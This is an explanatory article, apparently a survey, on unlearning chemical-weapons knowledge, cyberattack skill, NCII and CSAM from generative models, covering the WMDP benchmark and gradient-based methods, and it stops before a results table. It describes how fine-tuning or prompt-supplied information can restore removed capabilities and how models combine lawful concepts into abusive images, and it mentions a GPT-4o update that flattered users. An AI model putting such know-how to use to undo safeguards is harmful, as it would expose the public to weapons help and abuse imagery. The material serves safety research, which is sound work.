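# Unlearning chemical weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material in generative models

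## What does it mean to remove a capability from a trained model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material, or can no longer use it. The model should keep its other abilities. The idea started with privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it. Researchers have since applied the same tools to dangerous capabilities in generative models. In language models, their targets include knowledge of chemical weapons and skill at cyberattacks. In image generators, they include the ability to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

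In practice, two sets of examples define the task. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Losing a capability can mean removal, where the information is gone from the model, or suppression, where the model still encodes the information but no longer produces it. A user typing questions may be unable to tell which has happened.

### What a model stores, and where

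A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The activations differ with every input, but the weights stay fixed while the model runs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, deeper layers respond to more abstract patterns; in an image network, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces.

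Training sets the weights. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the loss measures how badly the model predicted each token from those before it:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the token that actually came next. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, shows which direction to move each weight to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. Training takes a small step the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$ with step size $\eta$, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Each example changes many weights, which many other examples also change, and nothing in the procedure stores a fact in a particular place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) therefore stresses that nobody can delete a piece of information from a model as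 they would delete a record from a database.

Most current work on unlearning in image generators concerns diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to real pictures, and a denoising network learns to estimate that noise. The loss is the gap between the estimate and the noise added. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting some of the estimated noise each time.

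A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors that steer the denoiser at every step. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) names CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, as the usual text encoder. An unlearning edit can break the link between a word and a kind of picture while leaving the denoiser able to generate that picture. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises early work on these grounds, because it tested only whether a concept's own name still produced the concept, when other prompts could still do so.

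### The retraining ideal

The classical definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with the one the developer would have had without the unwanted data, so it does not depend on where the model stores knowledge. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set and $D \setminus S$ everything else, which is the retain set in this setting. Write $A(D)$ for the model that training procedure $A$ produces from $D$. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes $A(D)$ and should return a model indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$.

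Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so the comparison has to be between distributions of models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard form. For every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, the unlearned and the retrained model have identical distributions; larger values allow some slack.

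Under this ideal, a model has to lose only the extra knowledge that came from the deleted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to delete two circles and a star. A model retrained without them gets the star wrong, since few other stars remain, but it still gets the circles right because it has seen plenty of others. A procedure could therefore satisfy the definition perfectly for the circles while barely changing the model.

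Retraining is also too expensive to repeat for each deletion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Feng and colleagues add that separate training runs settle on different solutions, so there is no single retrained model to compare with. Comparing distributions of models would solve this problem in principle, but it requires many retraining runs, and even one is unaffordable.

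The problem is harder for a capability because it is unclear which training data to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a reference model trained without *every* example of the behaviour, a set they call $S^{\text{full}}$, of which the forget set is only a sample. They concede that it may be impossible to list the full set in practice. They doubt that such a set even exists for general abilities like edge detection, which a model can learn from all sorts of pictures. They also note that researchers usually don't control the training data of the large models they work on, so some forget sets may contain text that the model never saw.

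Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that what a model should forget is a policy decision, which inspecting the training data cannot settle. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget how to help build a bomb must decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. This argument seems right, and would hold even if retraining were free.

### From one person's data to a dangerous skill

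Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "unlearning" in 2015, for systems that could forget particular data completely and quickly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation motivated much of the early work. Its Article 17 gives people a "right to erasure", better known as the right to be forgotten. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering models trained on a person's data as well as the data itself, though Bogen and colleagues point out that lawyers still dispute this. If that reading holds, destroying a whole model over one request would be an extreme remedy, since the model also learned from thousands of other people. Researchers have therefore looked for more targeted remedies.

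The retraining ideal fits that setting reasonably well. Somebody can, at least in principle, identify the records to remove, and if the complaint is that the company used them without consent, removing their influence on the model is the remedy.

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a generative model can produce almost anything, so the focus of unlearning moved from the model's training data to its possible outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore redefine the forget set as a collection of undesired outputs, together with any prompts that might elicit them, whether or not those outputs appeared in the training data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed help with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks among the capabilities that unlearning might remove, but warned that the methods often failed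 to remove them robustly.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, still regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. They argue that a privacy request concerns identifiable data points, whereas a model may reassemble a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that people want it to keep.

Researchers have not agreed on what "machine unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for deleting a specified dataset, judged against retraining, and use other names for everything else now called unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues, whose proposal appeared within months of Yoon's, want to call that kind of deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Most safety researchers still use the term broadly, so readers of a claim of successful unlearning need to check what the model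 was compared with.

### How unlearning differs from refusals and filters

Developers have other ways to keep a model from giving harmful help. They differ in what they change, and so in what remains in the model.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it changes | What the weights still encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Before training | The training data | Nothing learned directly from the excluded material, but whatever the model can infer from the rest |
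| Refusal training | After training | The weights, so that the model declines certain requests | The underlying knowledge |
| Unlearning | After training | The weights, so that the model cannot produce or use the target material | Anything from nearly all of it to very little, depending on method and target |
| Input and output filters | While the model runs | Nothing in the model; separate software blocks prompts or answers | Everything |

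Refusal training and unlearning are less distinct than they appear in the table. Yoon and colleagues sort methods called "unlearning" by intent. Some lower the probability of particular outputs, while others scramble the activations on targeted inputs, overwrite one fact with another, or teach the model to reply that it does not know. None of these methods guarantees a match with a retrained model, and some make the model less like one. A retrained model might give a partly correct or sensible answer to a question about the forgotten topic, so a model that emits nonsense or a blanket refusal can get a better "forgetting" score while resembling a retrained model less. Yoon and colleagues likewise interpret a lower score on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, as evidence that a capability has been suppressed.

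There are practical reasons to settle for suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

Bogen and colleagues observe that an output filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to stop pictures of him from reaching users. The system would therefore still contain knowledge of Spiderman even if the image model itself had lost all of it.

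### Removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals

Bogen and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, argue that removal and suppression are not interchangeable. Removal takes particular items out of the training data, while suppression limits what the model produces, which depends on patterns learned from many items. A suppressed model may still encode the material. A model retrained without the material may still produce something very like it, because these models generalise beyond their training examples, which is what makes them useful.

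Their worked example is Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. This makes it close to a model retrained without the unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey. It still draws a recognisable Mickey when asked, because some of the licensed pictures were personal photographs that included him, like those visitors take at Disney World.

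The Mickey example doesn't fully support the argument, because Mickey was in the data in another form and the attempt to find every copy failed. The paper's second example, a telephone number, comes closer to true recombination. A model retrained without any document containing that number has still seen many others and learned how they look, so it can put together the same digits.

Excluding more material does not solve the problem either. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model could not generate Spiderman might exclude comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human figure, but the result would be a very poor image generator. Bogen and colleagues see the same dilemma in chemistry, where nobody wants a model without high-school knowledge, but dangerous knowledge follows from principles in the high-school curriculum.

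Users can also supply information that training left out by including it in a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been missing. Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term from earlier work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Someone who already has the other information needed can also use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose, and no change to the model will prevent this.

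Removal is not guaranteed to work, but it may still succeed in a given case, and Bogen and colleagues accept that taking data out may make similar outputs less likely. How much less likely will depend on the target. A cartoon mouse is easy to reconstruct from fragments, but a body of specialised technical knowledge may not be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction based on experiments on filtering training data, in which excluding whole scientific domains seems to give more durable protection than excluding examples of a simple tendency such as toxicity.

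Removing some material matters regardless of how it affects the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues single out CSAM in training data because the content is itself illegal, so removing it may be necessary, though still not sufficient.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When a company has this control, suppressing a capability may be good enough, because the public can access only the model's outputs.

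Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't enforce the controls around it. Casper and colleagues note that users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and that the developer can't monitor use centrally or recall copies. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, but it could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads a month.

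The only remaining protection is in the weights, and users can alter those as well. Further training on new examples, known as fine-tuning, can bring back harmful behaviour, and Casper and colleagues report that this sometimes happens even when the person doing it has no harmful aim. Users can't tell through a chat window whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, but the difference matters once they can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning only has to re-expose suppressed knowledge, whereas someone has to find truly absent knowledge and teach it to the model.

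The division is imperfect because what matters is who can change the weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. Researchers have broken safeguards this way too.

This explains why people who want open releases to continue are interested in unlearning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of policy proposals for open-weight AI, lists it among promising safeguards but describes such approaches as early-stage and technically demanding. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for developers to test models against deliberate, harmful retraining before releasing the weights.

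## Which harmful capabilities are targeted, and how do they differ?

Chemical weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills, NCII and CSAM have little in common beyond being harmful. An unlearning method that works on one may fail on another, and good evidence about one may be of little use for judging the rest.

### Information, skill and image

Knowledge of chemical weapons consists mostly of facts and procedures. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides it by stage, from obtaining materials to deploying the weapon. Data filtering seems to keep scientific knowledge out of a model more durably than it keeps out a tendency like toxicity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that this is because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. Their experiments were in biology, so applying the idea to chemistry is an extrapolation,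 though a natural one.

Cyberattack capability includes facts too, but much of it is the ability to read code, notice a mistake and work out what the mistake allows. Programmers use the same ability to find and fix bugs. Developers probably can't prevent a model from learning it by leaving documents out of the training data, unless they leave out programming altogether.

An intimate image is non-consensual (NCII) if the person shown did not consent to it, which can't be determined from the image alone. The same image could be one that someone chose to share or one that someone else made to humiliate them. A model can also produce NCII of a person who was not in its training data. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes "nudifying", in which software synthetically removes the clothing from a photograph that the user supplies. The paper is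 about children, but the same holds for adults.

Whether an image is CSAM depends on what it shows, regardless of consent. A model may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contains none. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism concept fusion, in which a model learns two concepts from separate pictures and then combines them. They demonstrated it with harmless concepts by training diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but none showing both. With enough training data, the models could still generate blonde people wearing eyeglasses. Their concern is that a model could similarly combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content, either of which may be lawful.

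Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) overlap. A sexualised edit of a real child's photograph is CSAM, and it also harms an identifiable person, as NCII does.

### The four targets compared

| | Chemical weapons knowledge | Cyberattack capability | NCII | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language model | Language model, often with tools for running code | Image generator or editor | Image generator or editor |
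| Possible forget set | Specialist technical text | Text and code about attacks | Stand-ins: adult nudity, or pictures of named people | Stand-ins: adult sexual content |
| May researchers hold it? | Mostly, with care over export controls | Mostly | Lawful adult images, generally; real NCII raises legal and ethical problems | Stand-ins, generally; CSAM itself, almost never |
| Closest legitimate abilities | Chemistry teaching, toxicology, industrial safety | Programming, debugging, network defence | Portraits, photo editing, nudity in art and medicine | Ordinary and medical pictures of children |
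| Measure of success | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy, practical tasks | Nudity detectors, which cannot check consent | Indirect tests only |
| One output or sustained help? | Mostly sustained help | Mostly sustained help, but one working program can be reused | One image is enough | One image is enough |

Language models leave more work for the user than image generators do, because someone still has to understand and act on the text, whereas an image generator produces the harmful material itself.

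For text, the forget set can come from the target subject itself. Li and colleagues built theirs for cybersecurity by searching the code-sharing site GitHub, having a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content, and keeping those rated 9 or above. For the two image targets, developers use stand-ins and have to hope that removing a model's ability to produce the stand-in also removes its ability to produce the real target.

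The law is one reason for this. Li and colleagues took legal advice on US export controls before publishing, but they were able to publish. Kale and colleagues report that in the United States, hotlines and law enforcement can lawfully hold CSAM, while AI developers generally can't hold it or train on it, apart from narrow exceptions. Only law enforcement can generate it.

A careless method damages the closest legitimate abilities first, so both the retain set and the tests ought to include them. Image researchers have begun to test for such damage. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator, from which various methods had erased nudity. It checked whether they could still depict the right number of objects, place them correctly and give each the right attributes. The test prompts left out the erased concept, so a lower score would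 mean damage to other abilities.

Researchers usually measure the erasure itself by generating images from risky prompts and running a detector on them. *SafeRedir* (2026), for example, reports the reduction in detections across five categories of body part. Such a detector can identify nudity, but not who is depicted or whether they consented.

Nobody can run the equivalent test for CSAM, because even attempting to generate such an image is unlawful in several jurisdictions, as Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation*. They instead feed random noise through the model and inspect its activations, without completing an image. Their method detects whether somebody has trained a small add-on for an image model directly on CSAM. This is useful to websites that host such add-ons, but it doesn't establish whether an unlearned model could still produce CSAM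 by combining concepts that are lawful on their own.

Whether one output does the harm affects how much failure a developer can tolerate. Suppose each attempt at a prohibited image succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others. After $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts at an image works is about 95 percent, and the user can see at once which one did. Suppose instead that a weapons project needs ten correct answers and an unlearned model gets each one right half the time. The chance that all ten are right is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The user can ask again, but without expertise they can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. These numbers are only illustrations, and an expert who lacks one fact is much closer to succeeding than a novice who lacks ten.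 Still, partial unlearning seems more useful for chemistry than for images. Cyberattacks fall in between, because an attacker can often run the code to see whether it works, and can share it once it does.

The harm from one image can also last a long time. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list psychological distress and renewed victimisation among the harms to the children depicted, as well as extortion with fabricated pictures. They add that synthetic material makes it harder for investigators to identify real children who need help.

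### One unlearning project, four times over

A team could try to unlearn each of the four capabilities the same way, by collecting a forget set and a retain set, retraining the model, and then testing it.

For chemical weapons, the team can find technical papers for the forget set but has trouble choosing the retain set. Someone has to decide which chemistry knowledge to keep, and doctors need to know how a poison acts on the body in order to treat a patient. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions to measure hazard but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

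For cyberattacks, both sets are easy to collect, and the retrained model does worse on questions about attacks. But when a tester gives the model an unfamiliar program that contains a flaw and asks for a repair, neither result looks like success. If the model finds the flaw, it has kept an ability that an attacker could use, and if it doesn't, the team has broken something that programmers pay for.

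Developers can't define a precise forget set for non-consensual intimate imagery, because no collection of pictures separates images made with consent from images made without it. They could use adult nudity in general, but the model would also lose lawful art and medical illustration. They could instead use pictures of particular people who have asked for protection, but this would leave everyone else unprotected, and a user can upload a photograph of anyone.

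A team trying to remove a model's ability to produce CSAM knows what it wants to remove, but it can neither collect examples nor test for them afterwards. It might unlearn adult sexual content, one of the two concepts the model could combine to produce CSAM. It could then check whether the model still produces adult sexual content, but not whether it can still produce CSAM. Experiments with harmless concepts such as hair and eyeglasses help only to the extent that those concepts combine in the same way as the real ones, which the team can't check either.

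### How WMDP was built

Researchers who study weapons knowledge face a milder version of the same problem. They may hold a good deal of sensitive text, but they can't responsibly publish a benchmark made of it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is meant to avoid this problem by testing knowledge closely related to the dangerous material.

Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in 2024. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote the questions, starting from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. The cyber threat model, for example, covers gathering information about a target, finding a weakness, preparing an attack, carrying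 it out and keeping control afterwards.

The questions are spread unevenly across the stages. In the cyber set, 1,242 questions cover finding a weakness and preparing the attack, because the writers considered this often the hardest part, while 20 cover information gathering. In chemistry, 127 questions cover general knowledge of the materials and 19 cover purification. A model guessing at random on 19 questions would score 25 percent on average, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a result for purification alone means very little. For all 408 chemistry questions, the standard error is about 2 points.

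The WMDP Benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, such as a textbook account of the cell, which models are meant to keep. The highest is material too dangerous to publish. The questions come from the middle level, and each relates to the dangerous material in one of three ways: as a precursor, which somebody would learn on the way to it; as a neighbour, which is close to it in subject; or as a component, which is one of several parts it requires. Most of the questions cover offensive knowledge, so that unlearning would do less harm to people working on defence.

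At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and for biology and chemistry two further experts reviewed each question for sensitive content. The remaining questions were, by design, ones that specialists thought safe to publish online.

### Does losing nearby knowledge mean losing the dangerous part?

A low WMDP score is reassuring only if a model that has lost the middle level of knowledge has also lost the dangerous level. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts.

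The assumption's plausibility depends on how a question relates to the hazard. If a question covers a precursor or component that someone needs, a model without that knowledge is less useful to them, at least until they find it elsewhere. The assumption is weaker for questions about neighbouring topics, because two facts can be close in subject without one depending on the other. A perfectly precise method would remove the neighbouring fact and leave the dangerous one untouched. For these questions, the proxy works only if unlearning also removes nearby knowledge, which researchers try to prevent when they protect legitimate knowledge.

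Li and colleagues tested the assumption directly in biology, using 122 questions they had withheld from their dataset as too sensitive. They put these questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight language model, before and after unlearning with RMU, their own representation-based method. Both times, the model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, so unlearning appeared to reduce the dangerous knowledge along with the proxy knowledge.

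This is limited evidence, since it covers one subject, one model and one method. The withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones and may draw on the same papers, which RMU used as its forget set. The unlearning also affected more general virology knowledge. On the virology section of MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge, the same model fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give. If it had lost introductory virology altogether, it would fail the withheld questions however well the experts had chosen the proxy. College biology fell less, from 68.1 to 63.2 percent, and the WMDP chemistry score did not change.

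On multiple-choice questions, a model with no relevant knowledge could score well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 percent after RMU, lower than a lack of knowledge alone would require, which suggests that unlearning also disrupted the model's ability to handle questions of this kind.

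O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the 1,273-question test. For the first, they discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The first filter may be too strict. *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, warns that counting the questions a model can answer from the options alone exaggerates how faulty a test is, unless researchers also look at why the model succeeded. Neither version measures what a model could help somebody do, which O'Brien and colleagues say may depend on other abilities, such as working with images and using tools.

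Li and colleagues ran no withheld-question test for chemistry or cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the proxy may also err in the opposite direction by including knowledge that is mostly used for good. The cyber questions include 271 on background knowledge, and Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Reducing a model's score on the cyber questions to chance could therefore remove some knowledge for little safety benefit. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found a trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping a model useful, and likewise concludes that a low WMDP score is not enough to show selective forgetting.

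The proxy assumption has modest support in biology and is mostly untested elsewhere. If a model's WMDP score stays high after unlearning, the method has failed even on the easier material, but more testing is needed if the score is low.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from biology

Biological weapons are not one of the four targets, but much of the published work on unlearning dangerous knowledge is about them. The first WMDP experiments unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, and later researchers have often done the same. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) both limit their WMDP experiments to those two subsets. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also covers chemistry, the third subset, and so do Pan and Wang (2026) in *ICCU*, although their system applies written refusal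 rules without changing the model's weights.

Biology also has the best research resources. Registered researchers can download a forget set of 24,453 documents. There are also the withheld questions and the two stricter versions of the test, and O'Brien and colleagues have trained whole models with and without the relevant text. A partial effect is easier to see in biology because Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7 percent, about 39 points above guessing, compared with 44.0 percent in cybersecurity, about 19 points above guessing.

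These biology results are most useful for predicting how unlearning will work in chemistry. Both subjects involve specialised facts and laboratory procedures, and both overlap with material that schools and hospitals need. If a method can't keep biological knowledge from coming back, there is little reason to expect it to do better in chemistry. A success in biology is weaker evidence, since it may depend on a forget set made from the same papers as the test questions. For cyberattacks, the results are relevant to factual knowledge but much less so to skill. They are least useful for images, where the model, the training data and the content to be forgotten are all different.

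## How does gradient-based unlearning work in language models?

Gradient-based unlearning continues a language model's training with a loss that lowers the probability the model assigns to the text it should forget, called the forget set. It needs only ordinary training software, the forget set and a second set of text representing what the model should retain. The simplest loss destroys the model if training runs for long, and most later ones were designed to limit that damage.

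### Gradient ascent

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a whole text. Ordinary training lowers the loss $L = -\log p$. Gradient ascent takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Feng and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues with first applying this to text generators.

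Raising $L$ is the same as minimising $\log p$. Ordinary training has a natural end because the loss can't fall below zero, which it reaches at $p = 1$, but $\log p$ has no lower bound. Cutting $p$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers $\log p$ by 2.3, and so does cutting $p$ from one in a billion to one in ten billion. No value of $p$ counts as forgotten, so the optimiser keeps lowering it.

The push doesn't weaken along the way either. For each position in the text, the model computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next in the forget text, then

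$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

In ordinary training, the factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks towards zero as the model learns the token. In gradient ascent it grows towards one, so the push on the token's score is strongest when the token is already almost impossible. Minimising $\log p_y$ also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the leading alternative gains the most. After enough steps, a few tokens take nearly all the probability and the model repeats them. (This is a simplification, because training changes the scores only indirectly, through the weights.) *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models unlearned with gradient ascent and its variants, which gave very high scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens.

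Gradient ascent damages unrelated abilities because most of the words in a technical paper are ordinary English. The loss is summed over every token, so training also makes common words and normal grammar less likely, and it changes weights that the model needs for everything else. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B to remove biology knowledge. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell to 24.0 percent, but accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, was also close to guessing, at 26.9 percent.

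Gradient ascent starts from the finished model and computes its updates from the forget set alone. It therefore doesn't reverse the original training, in which each update started from the weights the model had at that moment, while the model was also learning from other text. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from their survey that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

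### Adding a retain term

The obvious remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference, usually shortened to GradDiff, combines the two:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^i_{\text{forget}}) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(x^j_{\text{retain}})$$

The first term lowers the probability of the forget texts and the second raises that of the retain texts, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Another option replaces the second term with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

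$$\lambda \, \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{retain}}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{retain}})\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model. The penalty is zero when both models give the same probabilities for the next token. It pushes the new model to match all of the original's predictions on the retain text, including the probabilities of plausible words that didn't come next.

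Neither version gives the total loss a lower bound. Making the forget set even less likely can outweigh any finite harm to performance on the retain set, so the result depends heavily on $\lambda$, the step size and when the developer stops training. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, GradDiff got the same two scores as plain gradient ascent, and the KL version was within 0.3 points of both. Asked when the State of Israel was established, the GradDiff model produced a string of slashes and asterisks. The researchers ran the competing methods at a shared toolkit's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved their results.

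A retain set also protects only knowledge and abilities similar to what it contains. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup that uses biosecurity text as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The Wikipedia text should help preserve grammar and general knowledge, but it protects ordinary biology less.

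Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, separately for the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and general text. They call an update "globally destructive" if the change on general text is at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two changes. Across 12 methods and four models, they found that methods with similar forgetting scores could cause very different amounts of collateral damage, and that the same method could behave differently in different models.

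### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. It is adapted from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original. NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer and drops the preferred one. With $p$ for the current probability of the forget text, $r$ for its probability under the original model and $\beta$ a positive constant, the loss is

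$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p}{r}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Substituting the definition of $\sigma$ gives a simpler form:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

As $p$ approaches zero, so does this loss, which means it has a lower bound. (Gu and colleagues describe it as inheriting gradient ascent's unbounded growth, but that doesn't follow from the formula they give.) Differentiating with the chain rule gives

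$$\nabla \ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + r^{\beta}} \, \nabla \log p$$

The last factor, $\nabla \log p$, is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. For each text, NPO therefore updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but scales the update by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely.

If $\beta = 1$ and a short answer has original probability $r = 0.5$, then $p = r$ at the start, so the weight is $2(0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1$ and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. The weight drops to $0.1/0.55$, or about 0.18, when $p$ reaches 0.05, and to about 0.02 when $p$ reaches 0.005, where training barely lowers the answer's probability any further.

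The weight depends strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same fall from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves the weight at 0.89. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 whatever happens to $p$, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. NPO also has no term that protects other knowledge, so developers generally still add a retain term.

### What SimNPO changes

NPO's weight depends on how far a text's probability has fallen from its original value, which causes two problems. Every text starts with a weight of 1, whether the model had nearly memorized it or barely learned it. Length also distorts the weight, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training halves the probability of every token. The weight is then about 0.67 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.002 for one of 100, so NPO almost stops training on the longer text while the shorter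 one still has a large effect on the model.

Simple NPO (SimNPO) removes the comparison with the original model and divides by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log p\right)$$

Writing $q = p^{1/|y|}$ for the typical probability of a single token (the geometric mean), the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2q^{\beta}}{1 + q^{\beta}} \, \nabla \log p$$

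With $\beta = 1$, the middle factor is 0.67 for a text whose tokens typically have probability 0.5, and about 0.10 if they typically have probability 0.05. From the first step, SimNPO therefore concentrates on texts to which the model assigns high probability. It also doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model for the forget loss.

### How the methods score

Gu and colleagues compared GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO on the same model, with biology as the target. They call the model LLaMA-3-8B in the results and Qwen3-8B in the accompanying text, but their description of the set-up suggests it was LLaMA-3-8B. The last column counts correct answers to general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer in its own words.

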